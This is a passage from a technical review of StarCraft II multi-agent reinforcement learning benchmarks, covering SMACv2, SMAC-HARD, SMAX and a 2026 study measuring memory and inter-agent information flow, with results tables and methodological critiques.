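With five Protoss units a side, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign types to agents, and the most likely assignments each occur in only 0.45⁵, or 1.8%, of games. The timestep and an agent's identity number therefore don't reveal whether it is a stalker or a zealot.

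SMACv2 has 15 maps, five for each race: 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11, and 20 against 23. The test games are new to the agents but are drawn from the same distribution as the training games, so *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is misleading when it describes SMACv2 as having a shift between training and test conditions.

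When the armies are equal, the mirrored starts also allow an agent to work out where an enemy starts by seeing where a teammate starts, even if that enemy is far out of sight.

Ellis and colleagues also fixed a bug in the original code that sometimes rewarded the team when enemies healed. This bug contradicts Michalski and colleagues' description of the original reward.

### The same algorithms on the new maps

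Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO, QPLEX and an open-loop version of MAPPO for 10 million steps, with three runs each, and published the win rates as curves. On maps with equal armies, the four standard algorithms won about as often as they lost. They rarely won on maps with extra enemies, and did worst with 20 units against 23. The Zerg maps were harder than the others, but team size made little difference to win rates.

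QMIX generally did best. It was far ahead of MAPPO on two Protoss maps, though MAPPO was still improving on several of the larger maps when training ended. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so giving the critic global information again helped little.

The open-loop agents learned no good policy on any SMACv2 map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. On the original maps, such a failure could mean that the agents had missed a winning sequence of actions. That is much less likely on SMACv2, because one sequence would have to work for many different teams and starting positions. This comparison is the best evidence that SMACv2 tests whether agents can respond to what they observe, which many of the original maps do not.

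The low win rates are weaker evidence of difficulty. Ellis and colleagues tried six combinations of settings for QMIX, fewer than the 576 available in the 2021 search on the original maps. More tuning might raise the SMACv2 scores as well.

### Where the difficulty comes from

To find out which mattered most, Ellis and colleagues undid the changes one at a time and retrained MAPPO on the maps with five units per side.

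| Change to SMACv2 | Effect on MAPPO |
|---|---|
| Fixed starting positions | win rates close to 100% |
| Only "reflect" or only "surround" starts | about as hard as both together |
| Less variety in unit types | easier, by a large margin for the easiest mix |
| Original sight and attack ranges | slightly easier |
| Agents without memory | clearly worse, but still reasonable policies |

Random starting positions matter most, since MAPPO won nearly every game without them even though the teams still varied. Random starts make games differ, but they also scatter or surround a team that would otherwise begin in a tight group. A surrounded team is at a disadvantage even if it starts the same way every time. Training on a single scattered start, repeated in every game, would show how much of the difficulty comes from variety and how much from a worse position.

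Ellis and colleagues conclude from the last row that the main challenge in SMACv2 is handling varied battles, and that hidden information matters less. Researchers tested this again in 2026 by comparing the old and new maps. Memory mattered most on the Zerg map. This may be because banelings also hurt their own side, so teammates have a reason to stay apart and therefore see different things.

### Predicting the team's value again

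Ellis and colleagues also repeated their prediction test, in which a network estimates QMIX's team value with some or all features hidden. The table compares three SMACv2 maps with 5m_vs_6m, the least predictable of the original maps tested. Errors are percentages of the average value, and the gaps were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Map | Nothing hidden | Everything hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
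| 5m_vs_6m | 14 | 21 | 7 |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 9 | 24 | 15 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 16 | 33 | 18 |

The gap is at least 12 points on the new maps and at most 7 on the original ones, which Ellis and colleagues take as a sign that SMACv2 is significantly more random. Their case is weakest for the Protoss map, where the error with everything hidden is lower than on 5m_vs_6m. The Protoss map's gap is larger only because its baseline error is so small.

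Simple subtraction is also questionable for errors of this kind. If the baseline error is independent of the error caused by hiding the features, their squares add up, and the part due to hiding is

$$\sqrt{e_{\text{everything}}^2 - e_{\text{nothing}}^2}$$

This gives about 16% for 5m_vs_6m, 17% for Protoss, 22% for Terran and 29% for Zerg. By this measure, the Terran and Zerg maps are clearly less predictable than any of the original maps tested, while the Protoss map is about as predictable as 5m_vs_6m.

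### Is SMACv2 saturating too?

Results from 2025 and 2026 do not suggest that it is. *MAGIC* (2026), which proposes a learning method based on the agents' causal influence on one another, compares six methods on five original maps and one SMACv2 map. The table gives win rates in percent for three of the methods, averaged over five runs.

| Map | QMIX | MAPPO | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 92.4 | 94.1 | 97.8 |
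| 5m_vs_6m | 78.5 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| corridor | 48.2 | 54.8 | 83.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 58.6 | 71.2 | 85.2 |
| MMM2 | 74.2 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 (SMACv2) | 36.8 | 47.5 | 66.5 |

All three methods had their lowest scores on the SMACv2 map. Even the best of the six lost a third of its games there, and the methods' scores differed enough to rank them.

But QMIX and MAPPO performed well below their best in *MAGIC*. They won only about half their test games on corridor, where both had won every game by 2021 with other settings. Better-tuned versions would probably score higher on the SMACv2 map too, so 66.5% is a poor estimate of what current methods can achieve. With these settings, QMIX trails the best method by 35 points on corridor and 30 on the SMACv2 map, so the table doesn't show that the new map is better for ranking methods.

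The highest possible score on SMACv2 is also unknown. It may be below 100%, because a team that starts surrounded may sometimes lose however well it plays.

Other recent papers differ on how well SMACv2 separates methods. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method won significantly more games than all the others it tested. Tao and colleagues found no clear difference in win rate between their method and QMIX. Methods can tie even on an unsaturated map, where a better method has room to stand out.

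Success on the original maps does not always carry over to SMACv2. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) presents its SMACv2 results as a limitation of its method, which did better on the original maps. However, the method trained for far fewer steps than QMIX and MAPPO, so the comparison with them was not fair.

SMACv2 may be easier than the original when rewards are sparse. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), IPPO trained with a sparse reward never won on 3m, 2s3z or 6h_vs_8z. According to the paper's text, it won some games on SMACv2, but a figure caption puts its win rate there at effectively zero. If the text is right, random starts may occasionally give an untrained team an easy win to learn from.

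Researchers also tend to choose the smallest maps. *MAGIC* uses one SMACv2 map and *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses three, all with five units a side. Small teams take less computing power to simulate, and Ellis and colleagues found them about as hard as large ones. But this choice leaves out the maps with extra enemies, where the first algorithms did worst and later ones have the most room to improve.

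### Enemies that only one agent can see

Random starts force agents to use their observations, but nearby teammates still see much the same things. Ellis and colleagues therefore added the extended partial observability challenge (EPO) to SMACv2 to create meaningful partial observability.

In EPO, the first agent to see an enemy can observe it normally from then on. The environment then makes a random draw for each teammate, which succeeds with probability $p$. A teammate that fails the draw receives no information about that enemy for the rest of the game, even at close range. If the first observer dies, the next agent to come within sight of the enemy takes over that role, and the environment draws again for the others.

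Six agents fight five enemies on three maps, one for each race. The first agent to find an enemy can see it, and each of the other five can see it with probability $p$. On average, $1 + 5p$ agents can therefore see an enemy once the team has found it, which is 6 with $p = 1$, 3.5 with $p = 0.5$ and 1 with $p = 0$. Ellis and colleagues recommend $p = 0$.

The redesign also removes the list of available actions, because it would reveal when a hidden enemy is within range. An agent that orders an impossible attack now does nothing for that step. In a trial that kept the list, the value of $p$ hardly affected the win rates.

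With $p = 1$, QMIX and MAPPO nearly solved several maps. With $p = 0$, their win rates were low, and with $p = 0.5$ they were hardly higher. QMIX's performance fell less than MAPPO's when enemies were hidden, perhaps because QMIX makes better use of the global state during training.

The three settings differ only in what agents can see, so the drop in win rates is much better evidence about the effect of hidden information than any comparison between SMACv2 and the original maps. Ellis and colleagues hope future algorithms will close the gap through implicit communication, for example by having agents move in ways that show teammates where an enemy is.

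It is unclear how much of the gap any algorithm could close. In the two-rescuer example, no pair of policies can match a planner that sees both signals. The EPO experiments include no hand-written team that communicates well with $p = 0$, so nobody knows how high a score is possible there.

It is also somewhat unclear what the gap measures. In one place, Ellis and colleagues describe $p = 0$ as the setting where only the first agent to see an enemy can target it. Elsewhere they write that agents must infer or communicate which enemies they can attack, which suggests that a well-informed guess can succeed. If agents can't attack enemies hidden from them, the team can't focus its fire, and some of the gap comes from lost firepower instead of missing information.

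### New scripts for the enemy

SMACv2 kept the original scripted opponent. In the experiments with different unit types, Ellis and colleagues noticed that the enemies chased agents so readily that the agents could lure them out of position.

Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, describe a more serious weakness on the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The agents hide while the enemies advance. Three enemy zealots reach the team's starting point, find nobody to attack and get stuck there. The agents can then kill the enemies one by one. Deng and colleagues write that many trained teams win this way. A high score on one of the hardest original maps may therefore partly reflect a flaw in the enemy's orders.

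SMAC-HARD keeps the original armies but gives the enemy new scripts and picks one at random for each game. A system of language models wrote scripts for both sides, played them against each other and revised them until the win rates settled. Researchers can also add their own scripts or let a learning algorithm control the enemy.

In a small experiment on 10m_vs_11m, a mixture of two enemy scripts was much harder to beat than either script alone. Enemies shoot at the nearest marine in one script and at the weakest in the other. After 2 million steps, QMIX and MAPPO won all or nearly all games against either script alone. When the game chose between the two at random, QMIX won only 37% of games and MAPPO 39%.

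A wounded marine should step back if enemies shoot at the nearest marine, but step forward and draw their fire while its teammates attack if they shoot at the weakest. Agents facing the mixture of the two scripts have to watch the enemies to find out which response is right. This requires adaptation, but it is not meaningful partial observability, because any agent near the fighting can work out the right response without a teammate's help.

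### Agents trained on the old script

Deng and colleagues also trained agents against the original script for 10 million steps and then tested them against the new scripts. The table compares these agents with agents trained against the new scripts from the start, giving win rates as percentages of games against the new scripts.

| Map | QMIX, trained on new scripts | QMIX, trained on old script | MAPPO, trained on new scripts | MAPPO, trained on old script |
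|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 8m | 96 | 4 | 64 | 5 |
| 2s3z | 41 | 5 | 87 | 12 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 68 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| MMM2 | 28 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| corridor | 31 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99 | 34 | 99 | 41 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 79 | 75 | 99 | 45 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 34 | 53 | 94 | 54 |
| **Average over all 23 maps** | **58** | **12** | **57** | **11** |

On 12 of the 23 maps, none of the four algorithms in this test won a game after training on the old script. On 3m, agents trained on the new scripts won nearly every game, so the battle is easy to win, but those trained on the old script almost always lost.

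On the map 2m_vs_1z, even training on the new scripts didn't help. Under the old script, two marines could take turns attacking so that the zealot kept changing its target. In SMAC-HARD, the zealot sticks to one marine, which has to keep running while the other shoots. The new opponent makes the map much harder, so the scores of zero don't show whether skills transfer.

Skills transferred best on the maps with stalkers and zealots. Deng and colleagues argue that the harder of these maps require agents to learn proper kiting, which works against any script, while 3s_vs_3z can be won by attacking aggressively. The results support this only in part. MAPPO's win rate rises from 41% to 54% as the number of zealots grows, but QMIX's is highest with four zealots, and that of another algorithm, HAPPO, falls from 37% to zero. On 3s_vs_5z, QMIX did better after training against the old script than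 against the new ones, which suggests that training against a single predictable opponent can work well when the skill learned is general.

SMAC-HARD had to rebuild the maps for two players, so another useful control would be to have the agents play the old script in the rebuilt environment. If they still won nearly every game, the rebuild could not be the cause of their failures against the new opponents.

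Several later papers test new methods on SMAC-HARD, including *MARPO* (2025) and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *SLICR* (2026) trains agents against one set of opponents and tests them against another. It adds trained teams as enemies and also offers the game's own AI at three difficulty levels. These levels may not be three distinct opponents, because Michalski and colleagues found that the level made no difference on three original maps.

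### Noise, stratagems, learning enemies and a second goal

MessySMAC keeps the original maps but makes observations unreliable. The values that an agent measures change sign with a probability of 15%, and the units take ten random steps before each game begins. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* reports that MAPPO made notable progress on only one of six maps in 2 million steps, though it learned to win most games on five of them without these changes.

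The noise may hide less than it appears to. If all the values change sign together, as the description suggests, an agent can recognise a false reading because its own health is negative, and can recover the true values by flipping the signs back. Win rates would then drop as the noise increases because networks have trouble learning this correction, not because the agents lack information.

*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 12 larger maps, based on classical Chinese stratagems, that reward planning more than skilful fighting. On one map, seven zealots are too far away to save their base from attack, but if they threaten the enemy's base, the attackers turn back to defend it. The paper tested 21 algorithms on the 12 maps with default settings, and nearly 80% of the algorithm-map pairings produced no wins. Some of these may produce wins with tuning.

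Agents can also win without finding the intended plan. RIIT won 93% of its games on a map where zerglings are supposed to burrow and attack the enemy base by surprise, but recordings showed that its agents didn't follow that plan. HLSMAC is meant to measure something different from SMAC, but its win rate doesn't do so reliably. Hong and colleagues therefore also record how often units use special abilities and how close they get to important targets.

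In *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), learning algorithms control both armies. Eight algorithms each commanded five marines against six controlled by COMA, the weakest algorithm in battles between equal armies. All eight lost almost every game. Li and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are extremely sensitive to small differences in army size. A simpler explanation is that five marines can hardly beat six that fight competently. If so, tuned QMIX wins 90% of its games on the original 5m_vs_6m only because the scripted marines fight badly. With a learning enemy the map is harder, perhaps too hard for any algorithm to win.

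*Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the team a choice of goals on a larger map, divided by a cliff that units can cross only by two bridges. Five marines can win by reaching a beacon or by destroying the enemy, and the nine variants differ in the number of enemies and in which goal is closer. Panda and colleagues found that existing methods can solve some variants but still have difficulty with others. Unlike SMAC, the map tests navigation and the choice between goals. But it switches off the game's fog of war, so it can't test whether agents can act on private information.

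## A 2026 test of whether the maps require memory and coordination

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) found that remembering earlier observations raised agents' scores on all nine original maps they tested. This is surprising if agents can win many original maps while seeing little more than the clock, because memory should then rarely help. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents in 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including three SMACv2-style maps, and also measured how closely the agents' actions depended on each other. None of the battles ran in StarCraft II, so the results are harder to compare with earlier ones.

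### SMAX, a faster imitation of SMAC

The battles ran in SMAX, an approximate copy of SMAC that Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues introduced in *JaxMARL* (2023). They wrote it in JAX, a Python library for running programs on graphics cards. With random actions on the 2s3z map, StarCraft II ran about 83 steps per second, while SMAX ran 2.7 million because it simulated 10,000 battles at once.

This speed makes large comparisons practical. Running four kinds of agent ten times each on twelve maps takes 480 runs. These would take 3,840 to 7,680 hours at the 8 to 16 hours per run that Samvelyan and colleagues reported in 2019. A PPO run in SMAX takes about ten minutes, so 480 take about 80 hours.

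The battles differ from the originals in several ways:

| | SMAC | SMAX |
|---|---|---|
| Units | StarCraft II units | discs on a flat surface |
| Protoss shields | grow back | replaced by extra health |
| Sight range | nine squares for every unit | depends on the unit type |
| Weapon cooldown | hidden from agents | visible for units in sight |
| Enemy | marches to a fixed point and attacks what it meets | searches for the team, using only local information |
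| Share of the reward for winning | 38% on 5m_vs_6m, less with larger enemy armies | 50% on every map |

SMAX has no medivacs, colossi or banelings, so it cannot reproduce MMM2, 1c3s5z, 2c_vs_64zg or bane_vs_bane. The nine original maps in the 2026 study are 3m, 8m, 2s3z, 3s5z, 5m_vs_6m, 10m_vs_11m, 3s_vs_5z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z. Rutherford and colleagues found that, even with the same armies, 10m_vs_11m was much harder in SMAX than in SMAC, and 3s_vs_5z was much easier.

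### Mutual information

Most of the study's measures use mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$ it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is zero only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

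In the example of the two rescuers, the victim is equally likely to be behind either door, and each private signal is correct 80% of the time. Signal and door match in two ways, each with probability 0.4, and differ in two ways, each with probability 0.1. The mutual information is therefore

$$2 \times 0.4\,\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25} + 2 \times 0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

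A perfect signal would give 1 bit and a useless one 0.

If both rescuers follow their signals, they choose the same door 68% of the time, so rescuer 1's signal carries about 0.10 bits of information about rescuer 2's choice. But anyone who already knows rescuer 2's signal can predict that choice with certainty, so rescuer 1's signal adds nothing. The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, which is the information that $X$ adds about $Y$ once $Z$ is known, is therefore zero in this case.

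### Four questions and their measures

In the table, $i$ and $j$ are two agents, $O_t$ is an agent's observation at step $t$, $A_t$ is its action, and $\tau_{t-1}$ is its record of observations and actions up to the previous step. $K_t$ is that record plus the current observation, and $H_t$ is the agent's memory.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does memory raise the score? | difference in return between agents with and without memory, plus $I(H_t^i; A_t^i \mid O_t^i)$ |
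| Does a teammate's information predict an agent's action? | $I(K_t^i; A_t^j \mid K_t^j)$ |
| Are simultaneous actions linked? | $I(A_t^i; A_t^j \mid O_t^i, O_t^j)$ |
| Does one agent's past influence another's action? | $I(\tau_{t-1}^i; A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j)$, averaged over all steps |

To test whether a scenario requires memory, Tessera and colleagues trained recurrent agents and memoryless ones, which receive only the current observation, and paired runs with the same seed and algorithm. They compared the pairs with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in favour of memory outweigh the others. If memory made no difference, ten pairs would all favour it only once in 1,024 experiments. A scenario passes if the test is significant at the 5% level and the recurrent agents' memory also helps to predict their actions.

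The second measure is meant to detect private information held by a teammate. Suppose marine 1 can see an enemy that marine 2 can't. The measure is positive if marine 1's view helps predict what marine 2 does, even after accounting for everything marine 2 has seen.

Suppose two agents observe nothing and alternate between left and right in step, so their simultaneous actions always match. Their observations don't reveal which move comes next, so one agent's action gives a full bit of information about the other's. The actions are linked, but by a convention that ignores the surroundings.

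Such conventions can produce high scores. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained four agents in a game where each earns reward for predicting the others' actions. Agents with normal observations scored 9.6 to 10.0, and agents with no observations still scored 8.9 to 9.2. When scripted partners replaced two of the four, every version scored below 5.

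**Influence over time.** The last measure leaves out the second agent's current observation, so it can detect a teammate's effect on what that agent sees. If marine 1 kills an enemy and marine 2 then switches targets, marine 1's past helps predict the switch. In a simpler task, where a "speaker" tells a "listener" which goal to approach, the measure exceeded 0.15. The study divides each information measure by the remaining uncertainty about the action, so 0.15 means that the speaker's past removes 15% of the uncertainty about the listener's action that remains after accounting for the listener's own past.

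Estimates from a limited number of games can be above zero even without any dependence. The researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within every game and recomputed the measures. For the last three questions, a scenario passes if the estimate from the real games exceeds the average from the shuffled ones.

### Memory helps on every StarCraft map

The table gives the number of scenarios that passed.

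| Question | Original maps | SMACv2-style maps | All 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does memory raise the score? | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 16 |
| Does a teammate's information predict an action? | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 26 |
| Are simultaneous actions linked? | 4 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 24 |
| Does one agent's past influence another's action? | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 30 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%), including all 12 SMAX maps but only 4 of the other 25 scenarios. With 37 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about two false positives, so it can't explain the SMAX result.

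This complicates the view that the original maps hide little that matters. If the current observation contained everything an agent could use, and memoryless agents learned to use it, memory would not help. But Ellis and colleagues made a narrower claim about meaningful partial observability, which requires one agent to see something that a teammate needs and can't see or infer. An agent may also need memory for information no teammate can provide, such as what it was doing two steps ago.

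The second question is closer to what Tessera and colleagues claim. Because the shares are equal, at 6 of 9 original maps and 2 of 3 newer ones, they conclude that several original maps already contain meaningful information flow between agents, and that the redesign may not have increased it as intended. But with only three newer maps, one different result would move the share from 67% to 33% or 100%. They also did not test the separate version of SMACv2 that hides enemies from some agents, which Ellis and colleagues added to create meaningful partial observability.

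### Does the simulator make the difference?

The memory result also conflicts with experiments in StarCraft II itself, where memory was crucial for QMIX agents on 3s_vs_5z but unnecessary on 3s5z. In SMAX, the gap between agents with and without memory is much larger on 3s5z than on 3s_vs_5z. The table gives the median difference in return between these agents, next to the StarCraft II results of agents that saw only the clock.

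| Map | Gain from memory in SMAX | Agents that saw only the clock in StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 1.24 | as good as normal agents |
| 3s5z | 1.17 | as good as normal agents |
| 8m | 1.13 | |
| 10m_vs_11m | 0.95 | |
| 5m_vs_6m | 0.36 | no good policy |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.34 | no good policy |
| 3s_vs_5z | 0.23 | |
| 3m | 0.23 | |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.17 | no good policy |

The new rules may explain the result on 3s_vs_5z. SMAX shows weapon cooldowns, so a stalker probably has much less need to remember when it last fired. Other changes could make memory more useful. An enemy that searches for the team may leave an agent's sight and return from elsewhere, so remembering where the enemy went helps. Both explanations are inferences from the rules, and no experiment has tested them.

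*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* provides more evidence that results depend on the simulator. Its memoryless agents solved nearly every map in StarCraft II. On 5m_vs_6m, adding earlier observations made training much less stable and effective in StarCraft II, but memory improved the result in SMAX.

But the training differed too. Tessera and colleagues gave each agent its own network, which in earlier experiments had sharply lowered MAPPO's win rates on several StarCraft II maps. The SMAX agents also collected 128 steps from each of 128 parallel battles before each round of policy updates, so 10 million steps allowed about 610 rounds, compared with about 3,100 in the MAPPO experiments of Yu and colleagues. With more rounds, memoryless agents might catch up.

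The training settings make the size of the gaps somewhat uncertain. Tessera and colleagues tried three learning rates, and the highest worked best in 45 of the 48 combinations of SMAX map and agent type. A higher rate might have worked better, since Rutherford and colleagues used one four times as high for IPPO. The clearest way to isolate the simulator's effect would be to train the same agents with the same settings on 3s5z in StarCraft II.

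### Memory as a clock

Another possible explanation is that recurrent networks can learn to count steps, whereas memoryless ones have to infer the time from their observations. On the original maps, where the starts are fixed, an agent can tell a lot about the state of the battle from the step number. Ellis and colleagues gave this number to both kinds of agent they compared, but SMAX's observations do not include it, so the memoryless agents there had to do without it.

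This explanation is also an inference, but it fits the pattern in the table. The gain from memory is largest on 2s3z and second largest on 3s5z, the two maps where agents with only a clock matched normal agents in StarCraft II. It is much smaller on the three maps where agents with only a clock failed, but those maps are also hard. If agents rarely win with or without memory, the difference between them is limited.

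Counting steps can't be the whole explanation, because memory also helped on the SMACv2-style maps, where varying teams and starting positions make the step number much less useful. Memory raised the return on those maps by 0.46 with five units, 0.40 with ten and 0.21 with twenty. The gain on 2s3z, which also has five units per side, was much larger, at 1.24. Counting steps might account for part of that difference, though the two maps differ in other ways.

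Agents may not need to learn what to remember. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) reports that single agents solved several memory tasks when the recurrent layers kept their random initial weights and only the surrounding layers were trained. The untrained layers still carry traces of earlier inputs, which the rest of the network can learn to use. A gain from recurrence therefore shows that some trace of the past was useful, but not that the agents learned to reason about hidden enemies or teammates.

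Adding the time step to the memoryless agents' observations would be a simple test of whether memory serves mainly as a clock on 2s3z, in which case the gap there would disappear. A remaining gap would mean that the agents with memory were using something else from the past.

### Using information without needing it

The information measures describe how trained agents behave, whereas the experiments with observations removed show which observations agents can do without. The two can differ because an agent may look at an enemy's health before every shot even though a fixed sequence of shots would win just as often.

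Tessera and colleagues make this point about memory. Some agents' actions appeared to depend on the past in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the score in only 16. Similarly, even if information did flow between teammates on six of the original maps, the agents might win without it.

A strong link between observations and actions is similarly ambiguous. On 5m_vs_6m, the current observation accounts for 68% of the uncertainty about the actions of memoryless IPPO agents, compared with 29% on the SMACv2-style map with five units. Agents on the original map could be reacting closely to the battle, but they could also be repeating a memorised sequence of actions, because if every battle unfolds in nearly the same way, each observation also reveals the time step.

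### Why the teammate measure should be zero

The measure of teammates' information has a more basic problem, which the paper does not discuss. Its definition makes its exact value zero for every team with decentralised execution, whatever the map. During test games, each agent chooses its action using only its own history and current observation. Once these are fixed, the only uncertainty left is the agent's random choice among the actions its policy allows, and a teammate's information can't help predict that choice.

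The two rescuers' game illustrates the problem because it has meaningful partial observability, yet the measure is zero, as calculated above. The definition used by Ellis and colleagues concerns information that would improve an agent's choice if the agent had it, but the measure only detects information that predicts what the agent does without it.

The study's result for Hanabi shows the same mismatch. Players in this cooperative card game see their teammates' cards but not their own, so teammates hold the information each player needs, but Hanabi still failed the test for teammates' information.

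Positive values must therefore come from estimation. The estimator can't hold an agent's observation, a long list of numbers, exactly fixed, so it compares moments when the agent saw similar but slightly different things. A nearby teammate sees much the same battle, so its view can fill in some of the detail lost in that comparison. A positive estimate may mean that teammates have overlapping information, which is nearly the opposite of what the measure is meant to detect.

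The published results contain a check on such errors. A memoryless agent acts only on its current observation, so past observations add nothing to a prediction of its action, and its true memory measure is zero. Yet the estimates for memoryless IPPO agents are 0.07 on 3s5z and 0.17 in one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked. Recurrent MAPPO's estimate for teammates' information on 3s5z is 0.08, which is within the range of these errors.

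Shuffling does not correct them. It also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations, so a teammate's view has no missing detail to fill in.

Tessera and colleagues cite Overcooked as evidence that the measure works. One of five kitchens passed in the original version, where agents see everything, compared with 9 of 11 in a later version that hides information. The estimates may therefore reflect a real difference between the two versions. But the original version had only two kinds of agent that could pass the test, and the later one had four.

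### A low bar and a missing intervention

For each run, the researchers took the highest value for any agent. They counted a scenario as passing if any of the four kinds of agent (IPPO or MAPPO, with or without memory) passed. They call this conservative because they report a property as absent only if no agent shows it, but this also makes a property easy to report as present.

A rough calculation shows how easy this test is to pass. If there were no dependence, and estimates were equally likely to fall above or below the shuffled average, any one kind of agent would pass half the time. With four independent chances, at least one would pass in $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%, of scenarios. If the four results always agreed, the figure would be 50%. The shares on the original maps, 44% for simultaneous actions and 67% for the measures of teammates' information and influence over time, are no higher than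 noise could produce. Requiring estimates to exceed 95% of the shuffled values, and correcting for the four chances, would make the test much stricter. The memory result is not affected in the same way, because it also requires a significant difference in return.

The measure of influence over time can be positive even when there is no influence. Suppose marine 1 stands slightly ahead of marine 2 and sees an approaching enemy one step earlier, and marine 2 shoots as soon as the enemy comes into range. Marine 1's past then helps to predict the shot, even if marine 2 would have fired at the same moment without a teammate. The paper's rule for this measure includes the phrase "genuine causal influence", but its discussion of the implications correctly states that the measures show statistical dependence, not causation.

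To find out whether one agent influences another, researchers would have to intervene. They could save a battle at some step, change marine 1's action, and run the original and changed versions with the same random numbers. If marine 2 then acted differently, marine 1's action would have caused the difference.

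## What studies of 2025 and 2026 still use the original maps for

The near-perfect scores on the original maps come from agents that trained on those maps for millions of steps and were then tested with the same teammates. Some recent studies keep the maps but remove one of these conditions, and the resulting scores are often far below the maximum. Another study examines how the agents in a team that wins every game reach their decisions.

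### Learning from recorded games

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded games and can't play any itself. The main difficulty is that it may overestimate the value of actions that never occur in the recordings, and it can't try them to correct the error. In a team, one agent's mistake also puts its teammates in situations the recordings don't cover.

*Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) tests an offline method, MAC-Flow, on 3m, 8m, 2s3z, 5m_vs_6m and 2c_vs_64zg, using recordings of good, medium and poor play on each map. MAC-Flow first trains one network to imitate the whole team by turning random numbers into a plausible joint action through a series of small steps. This network needs every agent's observations, so it can't control a decentralised team. MAC-Flow therefore trains a small network for each agent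 to produce its part of the joint action in a single step and to favour actions with a high estimated team value.

The table shows returns averaged over the five maps, out of a maximum of 20. Flow BC only imitates the recordings, while MACQL learns cautious value estimates for actions that don't appear in them. MADiff and DoF use diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise in many steps.

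| Recordings | Flow BC | MACQL | MADiff | DoF | MAC-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 18.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| Medium | 14.5 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Poor | 6.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 10.4 |

The easy maps are also saturated when the recordings are good. On 3m, Flow BC reached the maximum return of 20.0 by imitation alone. With poor recordings, the best method earned little more than half the maximum, though nobody knows how much more any algorithm could earn from them.

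These figures are returns, so they give only a rough idea of how often the teams won. On 5m_vs_6m, a team earns 20 for a win and at most about 12 for a defeat, if the rewards follow SMAC's default and there is no discounting. On that basis, MAC-Flow's return of 18.6 with good recordings implies a win rate between 82% and 93%, and its 15.6 with medium recordings implies 45% to 78%. With poor recordings its return was 9.8, which a team could earn without winning any games.

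Over all 15 sets of recordings, MAC-Flow and DoF score almost the same, at 15.6 and 15.5. Lee and colleagues mainly claim a speed advantage, as MAC-Flow chooses actions about 14.5 times as fast as the diffusion methods. The original maps are useful for checking that the faster method doesn't play worse. On three SMACv2 maps, MAC-Flow did slightly worse than DoF, with an average return of 13.1 against 14.0.

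### One policy for many army sizes

Jeon, Cho and Sung (2026) set a harder offline task in *STAIRS-Former*. One policy learns from recordings of three battles and must also fight battles with army sizes missing from the recordings. STAIRS-Former is a transformer, a network that can process lists of varying length, and each unit an agent observes is one item on the list. During training, the method randomly leaves out some units to prepare the policy for armies of other sizes. It also keeps two memories, one updated at every step and the other only at intervals.

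The harder of two sets of marine battles uses recordings from 3m, 5m_vs_6m and a battle of 9 marines against 10. The policy then also plays nine unfamiliar battles, including 8m_vs_9m and 10m_vs_11m. Another set uses recordings from 2s3z, 3s5z and a battle with two stalkers and four zealots on each side. The table gives win rates in percent over five runs for STAIRS-Former and for HiSSD, the best of the three earlier methods tested. "Expert" recordings show strong teams, and "replay" recordings come from teams that were still learning.

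| Battle | In the training recordings? | HiSSD, expert | STAIRS-Former, expert | HiSSD, replay | STAIRS-Former, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | yes | 99.4 | 99.4 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| 5m_vs_6m | yes | 72.5 | 70.6 | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| 2s3z | yes | 90.6 | 95.6 | 5.6 | 20.6 |
| 3s5z | yes | 90.6 | 87.5 | 22.5 | 28.8 |
| 8m_vs_9m | no | 49.4 | 35.6 | 11.3 | 26.9 |
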